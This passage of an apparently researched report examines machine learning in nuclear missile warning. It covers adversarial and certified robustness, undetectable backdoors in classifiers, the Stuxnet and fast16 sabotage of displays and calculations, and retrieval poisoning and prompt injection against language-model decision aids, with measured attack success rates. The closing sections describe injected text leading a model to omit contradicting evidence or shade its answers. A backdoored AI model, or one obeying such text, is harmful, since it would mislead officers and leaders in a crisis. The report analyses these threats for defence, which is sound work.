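Slower updates make manipulation take about ten times as long, but they also produce about ten times as many false alarms after a real change. If the detector ignores readings that raise an alarm, as Kravchik and Shabtai's did, even the faster-updating baseline will never adjust to the new base. Staff would have to approve the change by hand, and an adversary could try to persuade them with a plausible explanation.

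Fixed models can also become less accurate as the world changes. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), malware classifiers that were retrained whenever a monitor detected a change in the data were much more accurate than those never retrained, and nearly as accurate as those retrained on a regular schedule. Malware probably changes faster than missile forces do, but new missiles, bases and sensors would eventually make a fixed baseline misleading too.

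Retraining whenever a monitor detects a change in the data has its own weakness, because the monitor doesn't identify the cause. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of networks of connected devices, few of the monitor's alerts coincided with poisoning. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) argues that a defender who waits to measure a change always lags behind an adversary who chooses when it happens. Adversaries can also target the monitor itself. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the monitors, so developers have to test the classifier and monitor together.

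A warning centre can run a moving baseline to catch sudden changes and a fixed one to catch slow changes. In the launcher example, the second reading, 3.19, would trigger an alarm against the fixed baseline but not the moving one. An analyst could then investigate what the launchers were doing and check other evidence before allowing either baseline to change. These checks take staff time after every real change in an adversary's forces, and if most find harmless explanations, the analysts may become habituated too.

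## Whether machine-learning warning can be proved robust

Provenance records, separate test sets and paired detectors make manipulation harder, but they don't show that it would fail. A government deciding whether to rely on a learned classifier for missile warning could ask its developers for stronger evidence, which comes in three forms:

- **Average accuracy:** the share of ordinary test cases that the classifier gets right.
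- **Empirical robustness:** the share it still gets right when testers run particular attacks against it.
- **Certified robustness:** a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter its answer to a given input.

High average accuracy says little about attacks, as the experiments on altered digits showed.

### Training against attacks

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes adversarial training as the most successful way to improve empirical robustness. During training, a program takes a labelled example, searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, and adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. An altered missile track, for example, would keep the label "missile". The model learns to resist the kind of change that the program searched for, up to the size that the developers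 chose.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 98 hardened models from RobustBench, a public ranking. The test images were small photographs in ten categories, and the attack could shift each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. On average, the models classified 87.5 per cent of unaltered images correctly and 53.4 per cent of attacked ones. The most robust model scored 93.6 and 75.3 per cent.

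The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5 per cent of the unaltered pictures right, so the most robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Part of the difference arises because the two models have different designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the hardened models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate. A missile classifier with only two categories might lose less accuracy, but a warning centre would face a higher risk of false alarms or missed events every day and would benefit only when someone attacked the classifier.

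Hardening against one kind of change may also give little protection against another. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points across ten hardened models for the worst case over several ways of measuring a change.

Measured robustness is also only an upper limit on true robustness, because a better attack may find more errors. Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences against adversarial examples with variants of simple, known attacks. The usual mistake is to test a defence against a fixed set of attacks, when a real attacker can study the defence and adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models with attacks adapted to each defence. In the original evaluations, most of these defences had reportedly stopped almost all attacks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time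 against most of them.

The researchers could try again after each failure, whereas an adversary facing a secret warning classifier would get little or no feedback, so their result doesn't show that the adversary would succeed. It does mean that a supplier's own robustness figures deserve little trust unless an independent team has tried to break the same defence.

The 2025 taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, lists attacks that testers can try and gives buyers and suppliers a common vocabulary. For models that classify or predict, it separates evasion (crafted inputs), poisoning and attacks on privacy, and it also sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. However, a classifier that withstands every listed attack may still fail against a new one.

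### What a certificate guarantees

Certification is meant to end this contest. Exact methods can prove that no change to an input below a certain size will alter a network's answer, but when Cohen and colleagues wrote, these methods worked only on fairly small networks. Their method, randomised smoothing, works with a classifier of any size. It makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer.

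Suppose there are two categories, missile and background, and a share p of the noisy copies come out as "missile", where p is more than half. The majority answer then stays "missile" for every change to the input smaller than:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) converts p into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For p = 0.99 that number is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the guaranteed radius R is about 1.16. If only 90 per cent of the copies were classified as "missile" (p = 0.90), R would be about 0.64.

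To prove this, Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would be easiest to fool while still calling 99 per cent of the noisy copies "missile", and found that it has a straight boundary between the categories. Only 1 per cent of the copies fall beyond the boundary, so it must lie 2.33 standard deviations from the original input, a distance of 1.16. Any smaller change to the input leaves more than half of the noisy copies on the "missile" side. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from p and σ alone.

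The program has to estimate p. If the classifier labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "missile", p is at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.37. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and the program must run the classifier 1,000 times for each input.

The table shows the 2019 results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius.

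| Guaranteed radius | Pictures with a correct, guaranteed answer | Unaltered pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise can increase the radius, but it also hides detail. Cohen and colleagues note that high-resolution images can tolerate more noise. An image in which a missile covers only a few pixels would probably tolerate much less, so the method may work less well for missile warning than for photographs.

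### Why a decoy can fall outside the guarantee

The method measures the size of a change by squaring the change in each input value, adding the squares and taking the square root. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of size 1 could alter one pixel by the full range, or 100 pixels by 0.1 each. A heat source that brightened 100 pixels by 0.2 each would produce a change of size 2, well outside a radius of 1.16.

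Researchers usually study small changes because they want a person to see the same object before and after. An adversary using a decoy isn't limited to small changes, because the decoy adds an object to the scene and may greatly alter what the sensor records. Even a real missile that moves a few pixels across the image could change it by more than the certified radius, although it is still the same missile. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on guarantees for other shapes of region, but developers would still have to describe the adversary's possible actions mathematically before proving anything about them.

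A certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is right. If a decoy looks enough like a missile, the classifier may label nearly all the noisy copies "missile" and give the wrong answer a large guaranteed radius. Dual phenomenology is a better defence against such a decoy because the second sensor may record a feature that the decoy doesn't imitate.

### What testing can show

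Developers who can't prove that a classifier is robust can still test it. Suppose it classifies 3,000 independent test cases without an error. If its true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The developers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

That rate may not be low enough, because a network that records 100,000 harmless events could still produce up to 100 false alarms. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million cases without a failure.

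The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble those the classifier will process in service. Launches generated by one simulator may all contain the same errors, so running millions more would reveal little about how the classifier would perform in a real attack.

An adversary breaks the assumption by looking for inputs that make the classifier fail. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, thousands of random shifts would almost certainly have caused no failures, yet an attacker who knew the weights could have caused one on the first attempt. Random testing can estimate everyday errors, but testing resistance to an adversary requires people who try to make the classifier fail.

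### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A dishonest supplier can undermine even that kind of testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no efficient method could find some backdoors unless it could also solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve in practice.

In the first result, a supplier can hide a backdoor in any classifier, provided that the buyer can only submit inputs and see the answers. The supplier adds a hidden check for a digital signature, the kind of code that proves who sent a message. Someone with the secret key can slightly alter any input so that it carries a valid signature, and the model then gives whatever answer they want. Without the key, a tester has no practical way to find even one input on which the tampered model differs from the original.

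A buyer who can read the whole model is safer but can still miss a backdoor. For two simple types of model, including networks with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a supplier can hide a backdoor even from someone with all the weights and training data. The supplier runs the correct training method on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses.

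The result for full access left room for doubt about modern networks, which have many layers. Two recent papers reduce that doubt. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to standard image classifiers, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved a related result for a class of deep networks, in which the backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that one of the 2022 constructions was weak, because an outsider could find stronger adversarial examples without the key.

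Some limits also favour the defender. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned data. A defender with full access to the model can reconstruct the rule that sets off such a backdoor, using no more labelled examples than the attacker needed to plant it. Getting those examples is difficult, since a warning centre might never have seen the trigger. The result also doesn't cover a supplier who tampers with the weights or the random numbers.

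Certificates don't solve the problem. Randomised smoothing assumes that the classifier is right about most inputs close to the real one, but a supplier can make it wrong about all of them. The classifier would then give the same false answer for every noisy copy of the input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason for a different approach, which removes backdoors without first detecting them.

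A program that adds numbers but gets some sums wrong illustrates the method. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The u cancels out, but the program has worked on random numbers instead of the ones an attacker may have prepared for. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The method works for some simple mathematical relationships, but nobody has shown that it would work for recognising missiles in infrared images.

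A government can avoid much of the danger by training the model itself. If it needs to use a supplier's computers, it can provide the random numbers used in training and require proof that the supplier followed the agreed method. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that such proofs require substantial resources and don't address the harder case in which the buyer also depends on the supplier's expertise.

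### Using a classifier without a proof

In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues argued against letting neural networks run nuclear operations unsupervised. They noted that adversarial training reduced the danger from crafted inputs but that nobody knew how to eliminate it. Benchmark results since then support them. An opponent of using machine learning in missile warning can add that real attack data doesn't exist, that certificates don't cover real decoys, and that a model from an outside supplier may contain a backdoor that no inspection can find.

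Governments may also have safer ways to get the same benefits. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop noted that AI is only one way to give leaders more time to decide. The Federation recommends comparing any proposed AI system with simpler technology, or with changes in doctrine or organisation, before adopting it.

Conventional warning software has not been proved safe against every decoy either. Horowitz and colleagues observe that rule-based programs often perform poorly in unfamiliar situations, and that automation, used well, can make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time. Agahi thinks advances in AI could improve how warning systems process and verify information. A classifier that detected a faint launch the existing rules had missed would be valuable even if it sometimes failed.

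The case for bounded use is that the system's safety need not depend on the classifier. In such a design, the classifier could add tracks to a list for review but couldn't delete any or raise an alarm by itself. A conventional program would process the same raw data separately, another kind of sensor would check the result, and people would make the assessment. An adversary who controlled every output of the classifier still couldn't use it to remove a launch that the conventional program had found. They could flood the staff with false tracks, so the centre would need to limit how many the classifier can add and be able to switch it off.

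Engineers can test this arrangement without proving anything about the neural network. They can replace the classifier's answers with the most harmful ones they can think of and see whether the staff still reach the right assessment. The staff need to be part of the test because, as the workshop participants warned, people may follow a machine even when they can see good reasons not to. If officers come to trust the classifier more than the conventional program, it will influence their assessment more than the design allows.

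The case for bounded use is therefore stronger where the other checks would be good enough without the classifier, and much weaker where a government wants the classifier to let it remove a sensor, reduce staff or decide faster. There may still be time to set such limits. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) say that putting AI into nuclear operations is a lower priority at the Pentagon for now, although work continues on using it to protect NC3 networks.

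### Fail-safe reviews

Governments can already examine such limits through fail-safe reviews. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes these as periodic, comprehensive examinations of a country's nuclear weapon systems, meant to find weaknesses and strengthen protection against accidental or unauthorised use. Each country can review its own forces without a treaty.

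*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces the term in nuclear operations to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum. Bombers could take off on warning but would continue to their targets only if they received a specific order. If communications failed, they would turn back.

The United States has carried out two comprehensive fail-safe reviews, and no other country is known to have done one. An independent commission conducted the first from 1990 to 1992, and the Navy later added coded control devices to its Trident submarine missiles. Congress ordered the second in the defence act for 2022, citing new cyber, space and information threats. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, although Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that it had not. The government has published little about either review, so outsiders can't tell how closely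 the second examined machine learning.

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative argued that AI may invalidate three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. The evidence against the third assumption is the strongest, given the results on adaptive attacks and undetectable backdoors. Whether human judgement remains central depends on how a government uses the model. The assumption that systems behave as designed was already doubtful before machine learning, since a faulty chip caused a false warning in 1980. It is harder to check for a learned classifier because nobody wrote down the rule the classifier follows.

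These problems require a different kind of review. The two American reviews were thirty years apart, but a supplier might replace an AI model several times in a year. Reviewers would need to examine each important change and assume that the model could give any answer, including the worst one.

They would also have to decide what a safe failure means in missile warning. A bomber that receives no order can turn back, but a failed classifier has no equally safe default. If it defaults to no warning, the centre may miss an attack, and if it defaults to an alarm, leaders may respond to an attack that isn't happening. The safest design would probably mark the classifier's result as unavailable and pass the raw data to the conventional program and the staff, who can take over only if they have a display that doesn't depend on the classifier.

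## False displays and the Stuxnet precedent

A display that bypasses the classifier protects a warning centre only if the data behind it is genuine. The best-documented attack on that kind of data took place at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The sabotage program Stuxnet was meant to disrupt the plant's machinery while the control room's screens still looked normal. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, attributes the program to the United States and Israel, citing unnamed officials who took part. Stuxnet crossed the plant's air gap on memory sticks and portable computers that workers carried in.

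Stuxnet came in at least two variants, which attacked different equipment and deceived the operators in different ways. Popular accounts often merge them.

### The pressure attack

Natanz enriched uranium in centrifuges of an obsolete design that often broke. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that Iran coped by adding a protection system. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from its neighbours, and other valves released any excess gas pressure. The centrifuges stood in groups of 164, called cascades, and operators were used to seeing a few centrifuges marked as out of service on their screens.

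The earlier variant, which somebody submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, attacked this protection system. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues reconstructed the sequence from the code in *Stuxnet 0.5*. The program first waited until the plant was running steadily, which could take about 30 days, and recorded the sensor readings. It then played the recording back while closing valves on most of the centrifuges in up to six cascades. Gas kept flowing in but couldn't get out, so the pressure rose and put more strain on the rotors.

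According to Langner, the recording of sensor readings lasted 21 seconds and repeated in a loop. Stuxnet ran on the plant's industrial controllers, between the sensors and Iran's own control software. That software kept working, but it received old readings and its commands no longer reached the valves. The screens and automatic alarms relied on the same readings, so they would have shown nothing wrong. More alarms would have helped only if they had their own sensors.

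The attackers seem to have deliberately avoided a catastrophe. Langner points out that the program monitored the centrifuges closely and could stop before it destroyed hundreds at once, an event Iranian engineers would have traced fairly easily. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that attacking only six of a module's 18 cascades might also have avoided suspicion, but calls the reason unclear. The Langner Group disagrees with McDonald and colleagues about what some of the valves did, though their findings otherwise largely match.

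### The speed attack

In 2009 the attackers began targeting the centrifuges' motors. In a 15-minute attack, the later variant sent commands to speed the centrifuges up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute. About a month later, in a 50-minute attack, it sent commands to slow them almost to a stop and then return them to normal speed. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, note that the machines may not have reached either extreme in the time available. In the second attack they might have lost less than a fifth of their speed.

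*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes how this variant also hid its changes from the operators, but Langner found that it didn't replay recorded readings. Instead, it suspended the plant's control software, which normally updated the speed values in the controller's memory. Any screen that took its values from that memory would have kept showing the speed from just before the attack. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a frozen number looked right. This was much simpler than replaying the 21-second recording, but it could work only on a reading that nobody expected to change.

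### How much damage Stuxnet did

Stuxnet is usually estimated to have broken about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues based this estimate on international inspectors' reports, which implied that Iran had removed and replaced that many in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Officials close to the inspectors said that up to 10 per cent could fail in an ordinary year. At that rate the plant would have lost about 220 in three months, so the breakage was several times worse than usual.

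The link between Stuxnet and the centrifuge failures is plausible but indirect. The code contained a normal motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, which matched Iran's centrifuges almost exactly. But Albright and colleagues couldn't confirm that the plant used the types of motor controller Stuxnet targeted, and poorly made parts might also explain the failures. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the same period, though it stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to produce. Langner says no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

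Sanger also reports a loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but dates it to the summer of 2010, after security researchers had discovered the program. The inspection data fit the earlier date better. Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by two years. Sanger reports that internal US government estimates ranged from 18 months to two years, but that some experts inside and outside the government were sceptical.

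There is no comparable estimate for the pressure attack, the only one that used the recording. McDonald and colleagues call its success unclear and take the later change of method as a sign that it hadn't fully achieved its purpose. The best evidence that false readings fooled anyone comes from Sanger's officials, who said intercepted Iranian communications from 2008 showed confusion about why centrifuges were failing. These officials had reason to praise their own operation, and they also described centrifuges spinning out of control that year, which fits the speed attack better than the pressure attack. Stuxnet shows that attackers could build a replay into a real control system, but there is much weaker evidence of how well the replay worked.

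### Making engineers doubt themselves

In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Langner argues that destroying all the working machines at once would have delayed the programme by no more than two years. Breaking them gradually could cause a similar delay and also leave the engineers blaming themselves for failures they could not explain. A participant told Sanger that the failures were meant to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid". Officials said Iran dismissed staff and shut down whole cascades to search for sabotage after a few centrifuges failed.

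Hagerott (2014), in *Stuxnet and the vital role of critical infrastructure operators and engineers*, goes further and argues that the engineers were the main target. His article builds on Langner's, so it isn't separate evidence. Langner inferred the aim from the code's restraint, but the attackers may simply have wanted to avoid discovery. The participant's statement is more direct, but none of these accounts quotes an engineer from the plant.

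Early-warning officers might begin to distrust their own judgement in the same way if a sensor kept producing alarms that nobody could explain, and they might then dismiss the next one. A commander can reduce that risk by having a separate team investigate the equipment before blaming the crew.

### False calculations

A second sabotage program, fast16, altered calculations instead of controlling machines. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the first public analysis, dated its core components to 2005 and found that it changed the results of high-precision engineering software. In May 2026, Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of its targets as commercial programs that simulate crashes and explosions. The malware acted only on simulations of high explosives, and the models it looked for matched those used to design nuclear weapons. When it detected such a simulation, it reduced some of the results,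 such as the pressure in the material.

Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that the false results would have made engineers think a sound design had failed. Symantec's more cautious published analysis leaves open whether the users saw false failures, false successes or just odd results, and says their reaction remains unclear. The physicist David Albright told Zero Day that the target was probably Iran, but that North Korea and possibly Syria couldn't be excluded. Stuxnet was already in development in 2005, so the two programs were roughly contemporary, although Stuxnet reached Natanz later.

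SentinelOne notes that users could have exposed fast16 by repeating a calculation on a separate system. But the program spread to other computers on the same network, so another machine there might have given the same wrong answer. The second calculation therefore needs to be run on a separate network, preferably with different software.

Warning centres also depend on programs that make calculations, such as using a missile's track to predict where it will land. Someone who altered such a program could give leaders a false picture even if every sensor reading was correct. Staff could test the program by entering the track of an old missile trial whose landing point they know. The test might miss sabotage as selective as fast16, which did not affect ordinary simulations, so a second program should also process the live tracks.

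### How Natanz differs from a warning centre

At Natanz, the same controllers read the protection system's sensors, operated its valves and sent data to its screens. An attacker who took over those controllers could falsify everything the operators saw about the gas pressure. The plant had many more instruments than the European plant its design was based on, but the extra instruments gave little independent evidence because they reported through the same controllers.

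A warning centre can compare satellite data, radar data and voice reports from several sites, so an attacker would have to falsify several data streams consistently and also deceive or cut off the sites' staff. But if one processing hub supplies every screen, the centre has much the same weakness as Natanz.

The attackers could also rehearse on copies of the equipment they were targeting, but a foreign warning centre would be much harder to copy. Sanger reports that the United States tested the program on the same type of centrifuge, using some that Libya had surrendered. Langner thinks the attackers must have tested it on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas.

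Normal readings at Natanz changed little, so a 21-second recording could pass for hours of live data. A warning satellite's view changes constantly as clouds move and the angle of the sunlight shifts, and a radar tracks known satellites that should appear at predictable times. An old recording would show clouds in the wrong places or leave out satellites that should be overhead.

A recording of quiet readings can only hide an attack. To cause a false alarm, an intruder would need data showing missiles in flight, perhaps from an exercise, and would have to make it match the other sensors' readings.

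Timing less clearly favours the defender. Iran had months or years to notice that something was wrong, and Sanger said in an interview published by the Belfer Center that for the first couple of years the Iranians knew only that centrifuges were failing. An intruder in a warning centre might need to hide an attack for only 15 to 30 minutes, about as long as one of the speed attacks at Natanz. But an attacker planning a nuclear strike would have to succeed on the first attempt, whereas Stuxnet's developers could try again after a failure.

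### What would expose a replay

Exact repetition is the simplest sign that a display is replaying recorded data, because real readings contain small random variations. Suppose a gauge reports once a second, and the last digit of each reading is equally likely to be any of ten values. The chance that 21 consecutive digits would match the previous 21 is one in 10²¹. A program that checks for such matches could detect a 21-second loop after 42 seconds. McDonald and colleagues found that one stage of the pressure attack could last about two hours, long enough for the loop to repeat about 340 times. The program would also detect a frozen value, but it would miss a recording that never repeated during the attack, or one to which the intruder had added random variations.

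Staff can also make a change and see whether the readings respond. If an engineer opens a valve and the pressure on the screen doesn't change, the valve, the gauge or the display is faulty. In a warning centre, staff could ask a radar site to send a marked test track and check that it arrives. They should run these tests at unpredictable times, so that an intruder can't prepare the right response.

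The receiving computer can also reject old data if each sensor time-stamps its readings and signs them with a secret key. This works only if the sensor signs the readings before an intruder can change them. In the pressure attack, the program altered readings inside the controller, so signing the controller's output would only have authenticated false data.

An instrument that works independently of the controller offers stronger protection. Langner and Hagerott both think staff at Natanz could have heard the speed attack, because the pitch of 164 or more centrifuges would have fallen and risen again. But workers wore ear protection in the hall, and neither author describes a sound that would have revealed the pressure attack. Detecting the pressure attack would probably have required a separate pressure gauge with its own display.

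Iran apparently reached a similar conclusion. According to Sanger, word spread among international inspectors that the Iranians had stopped trusting their instruments and were posting people in the plant to report by radio what they saw. Staff in a warning centre cannot watch a missile launch themselves, but they can check their displays by calling a radar site if the crew there reads from the radar's own equipment. If the crew is looking at a picture sent back from the central hub, they will only repeat the error.

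### When software summarises the readings

Operators at Natanz at least saw individual numbers. A language model summarising them might have reported that pressure was stable in every cascade, which would have accurately described false data. The summary would also have left out the best clues that the data was false, such as readings that repeated every 21 seconds or a speed that hadn't changed in its last decimal place for an hour.

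A language model's summary can mislead even if nobody has tampered with the readings. The model might omit that a radar site had stopped reporting, or describe three reports from the same hub as three independent confirmations. An officer who saw only the summary would have no reason to suspect either mistake. Public accounts of American missile warning don't describe a language model in this role, but the Defense Innovation Unit's planned technology for combining sensor and intelligence data could also put more processing between officers and the original readings.

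Designers can reduce the danger by linking each statement to the readings behind it and showing how old those readings are and what route they took. Missing data should appear as missing. A second model that reads the same feed is a poor check because it would receive the same false numbers.

Nobody can examine hundreds of raw data feeds in ten minutes, which is much of the appeal of a summary. A centre could instead keep a few simple readouts, from at least one satellite ground station and one radar site, that reach the staff without passing through the hub or the model. Officers would need to practise with these readouts in exercises where the summary is deliberately wrong, because someone who has only read summaries may not know what a normal radar readout looks like.

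## Manipulated inputs to language-model decision aids

A language model that summarises sensor readings works with data from the government's own equipment. In a crisis, leaders also depend on written reports, some of which an adversary can write.

A decision aid of this kind connects a language model to a store of documents. An officer types a question, such as whether a rival has moved nuclear warheads out of storage. The software searches the store for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model summarises the passages, suggests what they might mean and may propose options. Because the model reads the passages when the officer asks the question, its answer can draw on reports that arrived minutes earlier. An adversary can therefore influence the answer without altering the model, by getting a document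 into the store.

### Where the US military uses language models

The War Department (2025), formerly the Department of Defense, launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for all its staff, on 9 December 2025. Its first tool was a version of Google's Gemini that uses retrieval-augmented generation and checks answers against Google Search. The department says this makes the answers reliable, but a web search also brings in text that anyone could have written. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the department later added two rival models. Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the platform had reached that weekly number by September 2026.

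GenAI.mil began with unclassified work. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. The AI is meant to combine data and support decisions, but Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) notes that it isn't clear how the department will use the tools.

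Neither announcement mentions nuclear weapons. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes Correll, the head of Strategic Command, predicting an advantage for the first nation to harness AI for analysis, planning and command, but he isn't describing the command's own systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that a 2022 Pentagon strategy for linking its command systems includes both AI to interpret incoming data and the integration of NC3. Even that doesn't show that language models are used in NC3, let alone in launch decisions.

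Manipulated inputs are more likely to reach a leader indirectly. In a nuclear crisis, a leader could read an intelligence summary that a staff officer prepared with a general-purpose AI tool, even if no one had decided to put AI into NC3. Someone who plants a false report is relying on staff not to verify the intelligence adequately. Agahi reports that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets in the 2026 war against Iran. She cites the strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence behind them.

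### One false report, from website to briefing

Suppose an adversary publishes a story on a small regional news site, claiming that lorries took warheads out of a storage site overnight. The story's only source is an unnamed resident.

A collection program copies the story into the store along with thousands of others and cuts it into passages. The software calculates a list of numbers to represent the meaning of each passage, and the search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A story written to match the officer's likely question will rank high, especially if few other documents mention the site.

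The model then writes that "local reports indicate" a movement of warheads, leaving out the unnamed resident. The officer shortens this to "warheads reported out of storage" and puts it on a briefing slide next to a satellite observation. Nothing on the slide shows that the warhead report is much weaker evidence than the satellite observation. If the officer asks for options, the model may suggest a higher alert level, which would be a reasonable response to the summary as written.

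Each step has a simple countermeasure. The store can attach the name of the outlet and a reliability grade to every passage, the summary can state who claims to have seen the lorries, and the officer can read the original before making the slide. If nobody removes the story, the system will keep retrieving it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that poisoned content can affect many queries and sessions after a single insertion.

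### False content, prompt injection and a compromised model

In this example the model did its job. The document was false, and a person who read it might have believed it too.

Prompt injection exploits a weakness in the model itself. A retrieved document contains text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, for example to leave out any evidence that contradicts the document's account. This can happen because the model receives the officer's question and the retrieved documents as one run of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions to follow. A compromised model, such as one with a backdoor introduced during training, could misreport even accurate documents.

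A false claim in a document, an instruction injected into it, and a compromised model might all produce the same briefing, but they need different repairs. Deleting the document fixes the first two, whereas a compromised model needs replacing. To find the cause, investigators can give the same documents to a model from another supplier. If it reports them accurately, they should suspect the first model or an instruction that fooled only that model. If both models give the same wrong answer, the documents are the more likely cause, and a person reading the originals can usually see whether they contain a false claim or an injected instruction.

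### How often the attacks work

The measurements come from civilian systems, so the exact rates may not carry over to military ones. The results are still relevant, because Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, expect military AI to share the weaknesses of other AI.

*RAGuard* (2026) tested retrieval poisoning on a store in which 10 per cent of the documents were poisoned. Attacks on the undefended system succeeded about 10 per cent of the time. A layered defence stopped every attack in the test, but the system then found slightly fewer of the right passages. An attacker would find it very hard to poison a tenth of an intelligence archive, but might need only a few articles to poison a tenth of the documents about one obscure missile base.

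Defences can also cause errors. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without a defence. The defences prevented some attacks but also led to attacker-favoured answers that had not appeared without them, and a single success rate does not separate these two effects.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models, generally having to hide the manipulation from the user as well. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for the most resistant model to 8.5 per cent for the least. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type, because the contestants could see the conversation they were attacking. But an attacker can try repeatedly,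 and at 0.5 per cent per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Someone attacking an intelligence archive would get little feedback, and each failure would leave a document for investigators to find.

Those models date from late 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the organisers have since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. Newer models resist crude attacks better, but *On Task, Off Track* (2026) found that subtle ones still get through. In one set of tests on seven models, injections with a fixed goal unrelated to the task succeeded on the first try at most 2.2 per cent of the time. Injections that steered the model towards a wrong answer close to the right one succeeded 3.4 to 16.4 per cent of the time on the first try, and 7.5 to 32.4 per cent within three tries. The subtle attacks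 are more worrying for a decision aid because an officer would notice an irrelevant answer but might miss that the model had changed the date of a troop movement by a day.

Reports written by models are vulnerable in the same way. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write compliance documents from source material containing injected text. The success rate varied widely by model, averaging 10.7 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.7 per cent against a small open model. It also varied by type of attack. Attempts to override the instructions of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, succeeded 30 per cent of the time, while attempts to make it falsify content succeeded every time.

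A prompt injection can reduce a model's performance even when it fails to compromise the model. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents, attackers compromised 19.6 per cent of attacked runs on average, but only 8.4 per cent of those by Claude Haiku 4.5. That model's success at its real task still fell from 75.0 to 52.6 per cent under attack. An attack during a crisis, when staff have the most to read, could make a decision aid much less useful to them.

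### How copies come to look like confirmation

The false story about the warheads would probably spread beyond one website. A news agency might repeat it, an allied intelligence service might mention it in a daily summary, and an analyst might file a note about that summary. The store would then contain four documents that tell the same story in different words, and the model's answer might list them as four sources that agree. If staff also save the model's summaries in the store, the next search could return one of them as a fifth source.

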